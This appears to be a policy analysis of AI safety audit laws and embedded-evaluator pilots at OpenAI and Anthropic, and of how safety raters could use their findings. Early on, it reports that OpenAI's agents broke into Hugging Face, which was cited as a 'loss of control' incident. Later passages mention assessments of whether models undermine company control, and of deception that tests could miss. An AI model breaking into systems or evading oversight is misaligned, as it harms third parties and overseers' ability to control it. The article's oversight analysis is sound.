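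Officials can also make information public by taking a company to court. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's Attorney General called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an accusation, and the source of the number is unclear, but a rater could at least ask OpenAI about it.

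The EU's Code of Practice goes further, because it often calls for outside testing too, but companies send the full reports to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce severe risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both the Code and SB 53, so raters get one public framework from the company instead of two.

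### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on 6 July, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following the Californian and New York laws, with a few additions. The most important addition for raters is a yearly audit by an independent third party. This will be required from 1 January 2028 for frontier model developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

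The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework, which must cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the internal use of models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. An auditor could therefore have reason to read security reviews, monitoring logs and records of release decisions. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping the results.

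Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, describes the publication rule as "Summary and redacted report published within 30 days". The state's emergency agency and Attorney General also receive the results. If this works as intended, raters will get a yearly document on every covered company from someone who has seen confidential evidence. None of the other laws covered here requires such a document.

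How useful these reports will be depends on what is redacted. A report might list each promise in the framework and the auditor's finding on it, with only the technical details removed, or it might contain a page of general praise with most of the rest redacted. The first reports can't appear before 2028, and a developer below the revenue threshold doesn't need an audit, however capable its models are.

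### California certifies the people who check

On 9 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI assessors. SB 813 lets the state certify "independent verification organizations", which can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the bill's framework as voluntary, so companies can choose not to use an assessor. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the assessors. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* has only 1,669 words, so much will probably depend on how the responsible agency fills in the details.

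A rater could use a register of auditors to check whether the firm behind a favourable audit is registered, and perhaps whether anyone has complained about the firm. It couldn't use the register to grade OpenAI. The register may also have little to do with frontier AI at first. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a 2025 version of AB 1405 defined a covered audit as one that a state law requires. If that definition survived, neither a voluntary check under SB 813 nor anything in SB 53 would count as a covered audit.

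Another draft would have forbidden auditors to disclose information without authorisation, according to the machine-generated summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. Such a rule might reassure companies that fear leaks, but it would also stop auditors from answering a rater's questions without authorisation.

### What became of the September promises

The other measures are voluntary. In September, Anthropic pledged to give evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. On 29 September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as the other signatories, so five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index signed.

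Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarises the accord as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The "or" could matter a great deal, because an auditor might examine how a company decides to release its models, while an evaluator might only test one of them. OpenAI says it has committed to accepting independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither company mentions a duty to publish the results, so a signatory might keep its pledge by hiring an auditor whose report only the board reads.

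Anthropic acted first on the embedded evaluators, giving six METR employees the access described earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can share information outside the excluded categories with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Besides SecureBio, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face.

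Infobae reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is a bit generous, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. American examiners grade each bank but keep the grades confidential, so customers can't use them to choose a bank.

Besides its November report on Anthropic's pace, METR published a review on 20 October of another part of the company's August risk report. The review came only five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, so it probably drew mostly on earlier work. The embedded team doesn't seem to have published its own report by early December.

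### What OpenAI's assessors agreed to

OpenAI first set out its wishes. On 22 September, it published four areas that assessors should examine and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Then, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

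- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
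- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased OpenAI model, and read their chains of thought. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to give them more access, and pays for computing power but not for their work.

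Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". The second category could cover almost everything Transluce learns. But Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

A second restriction, which is worse for raters, bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well on released models but miss deception in an internal one. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full findings, but the public would see only that the tests work well on released models. A rater that relied on the public report might then raise OpenAI's grade.

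Apollo has somewhat different terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A rater could count such refusals, though it would have to guess what they were about.

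### Is this "employee-like access"?

Altman promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also thinks only two of the four can talk to employees. Apollo has a list of approved employees and must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it.

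OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The first point is fair, but an employee who wants to report a problem may not approach Apollo if Apollo must then tell OpenAI. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and this might leave Apollo unable to answer its main questions.

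For a rater, the scope of the four assessments is an even bigger problem than access. As thezvi notes, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They could produce excellent research on deceptive models without showing whether OpenAI skipped a promised test before its last release.

OpenAI did allow one broader investigation earlier in the year. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at the company, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They published their findings, but had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

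The investigation also used about $400,000 of AI model credits, which OpenAI provided for free, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Some estimates put the cost of an entire limited-assurance audit at that much. If raters want assessors to search millions of messages, they will need either a much larger budget or similar help from the company they are grading.

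### Who gets the evidence?

| Measure | Who examines the company? | What may they see? | Who receives the result? | What reaches the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Evidence of whether it follows its framework | The emergency agency and Attorney General | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | No outside auditor required | Not applicable | State officials get incident reports | Safety frameworks and reports on new models |
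| California SB 813 | A certified organisation, if the company wants one | Whatever a willing company provides | Depends on the engagement | Probably a list of certified organisations |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody; it registers auditors | Not applicable | The state keeps the register | The register |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators, in many cases | "Appropriate" access to models | The AI Office | A summary, where necessary |
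| White House accord | An external auditor or evaluator | No access level in the companies' descriptions | No recipient in those descriptions | No publication duty in those descriptions |
| Anthropic's pledge | Six METR employees | Roughly what its own risk teams see | METR and Anthropic | METR's reports, with narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's pledge, Transluce | Staff whom OpenAI approves | A few models, selected tests and documents | A board committee gets the full version | A redacted report on released models only |
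| OpenAI's pledge, Apollo | Six evaluators | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Apollo and OpenAI | Two reports, with redactions |

A measure can therefore produce a lot of confidential evidence that raters can't use. The EU's AI Office might learn more about Google from one full report than the AI Safety Index's reviewers learn from a year of public documents, but it has no apparent duty to share the report with them. A rater could try to negotiate access, but none of these measures seems to give it a right to the evidence.

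Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks the most useful in the near term because METR is free to publish, but it covers only one company. Illinois' audits should cover several, and to compare companies, raters need that coverage more than very deep access to one of them.

### What could feed a comparative grade?

The next edition of the AI Safety Index will probably come too early for most of this. Transluce is due to finish its six weeks in January 2027, and Apollo's four months will run into the spring. Until then, a rater could use METR's reviews of Anthropic and the documents that SB 53 requires. From 2028, it could add the audit reports from Illinois and check the auditors' names against California's register.

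These documents won't be easy to compare. Apollo, METR and Transluce are each studying something different at OpenAI, and METR's reviews of Anthropic cover something else. Even the audits in Illinois may differ a lot, because each follows the company's own framework.

Suppose company C promises to test every model before its staff use it, and does so for nine releases out of ten. Company D promises to test models "where appropriate" and tests five out of ten. An auditor could reasonably report that C broke its promise and D kept its own. A rater who copied those verdicts would rank the companies in the wrong order, at least on testing. If both reports gave the share of releases tested, the rater could compare 90% with 50% instead.

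A common format would therefore need the facts behind each opinion. At a minimum, an audit report should list:

- the models, departments and dates it covers, and its assurance level
- a finding on each of a shared set of controls, with "not checked" kept separate from "absent"
- the number of releases, alerts or incidents the auditor examined, and who chose them
- what the auditor asked to see and the company refused
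- the subject of each redaction and the reason for it
- who selected and paid the auditor

Part of this format already exists. Transluce plans to use the AEF-1 standard to describe the conditions it worked under, and Apollo has the right to explain its limits publicly, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But AEF-1 deals with how assessors work, so someone would still have to write the shared list of controls. Illinois could include one in guidance for auditors, if the law allows it. Otherwise, auditors and raters could agree on a list, and companies could let the auditor fill it in alongside the legally required report.

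### Would mandatory audits make ratings unnecessary?

Most air passengers never look up an airline's safety grade. They assume that a regulator would ground an airline that was too dangerous, and that is usually good enough. One could argue that AI should work the same way. An auditor with a legal right to access can see more than reviewers with a questionnaire, and the state can punish a company that fails. Ratings would then add little, and safety staff would still have to spend time answering raters' questions.

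This argument would be strong if the audits applied a strict common standard and a company that failed had to stop. Illinois' law is much weaker. It lets developers write much of the standard themselves, and only the Attorney General can enforce it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest company that needs an audit has annual revenue of $500 million, so a first violation would cost it at most 0.2% of that.

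Even a strict minimum standard wouldn't rank the companies that meet it. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all passed, a hospital choosing between their models still wouldn't know which company was the most careful. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of California's SB 813 would have had a state commission write "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceed the legal minimum. That would have separated good companies from adequate ones, but it wouldn't have ranked the companies that met the higher standard.

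Audits could also make frameworks worse. Once a company can be fined for breaking its own promises, its lawyers have a reason to replace "we will test every model" with "we may test models". Audit results would then improve every year while the promises got weaker. SaferAI's ratings would reflect the weaker wording, which an auditor who checked only compliance would miss.

Raters could leave much of the checking to the auditors once the reports are detailed enough, but they would still have to judge whether a company's commitments were substantial enough to be worth checking.
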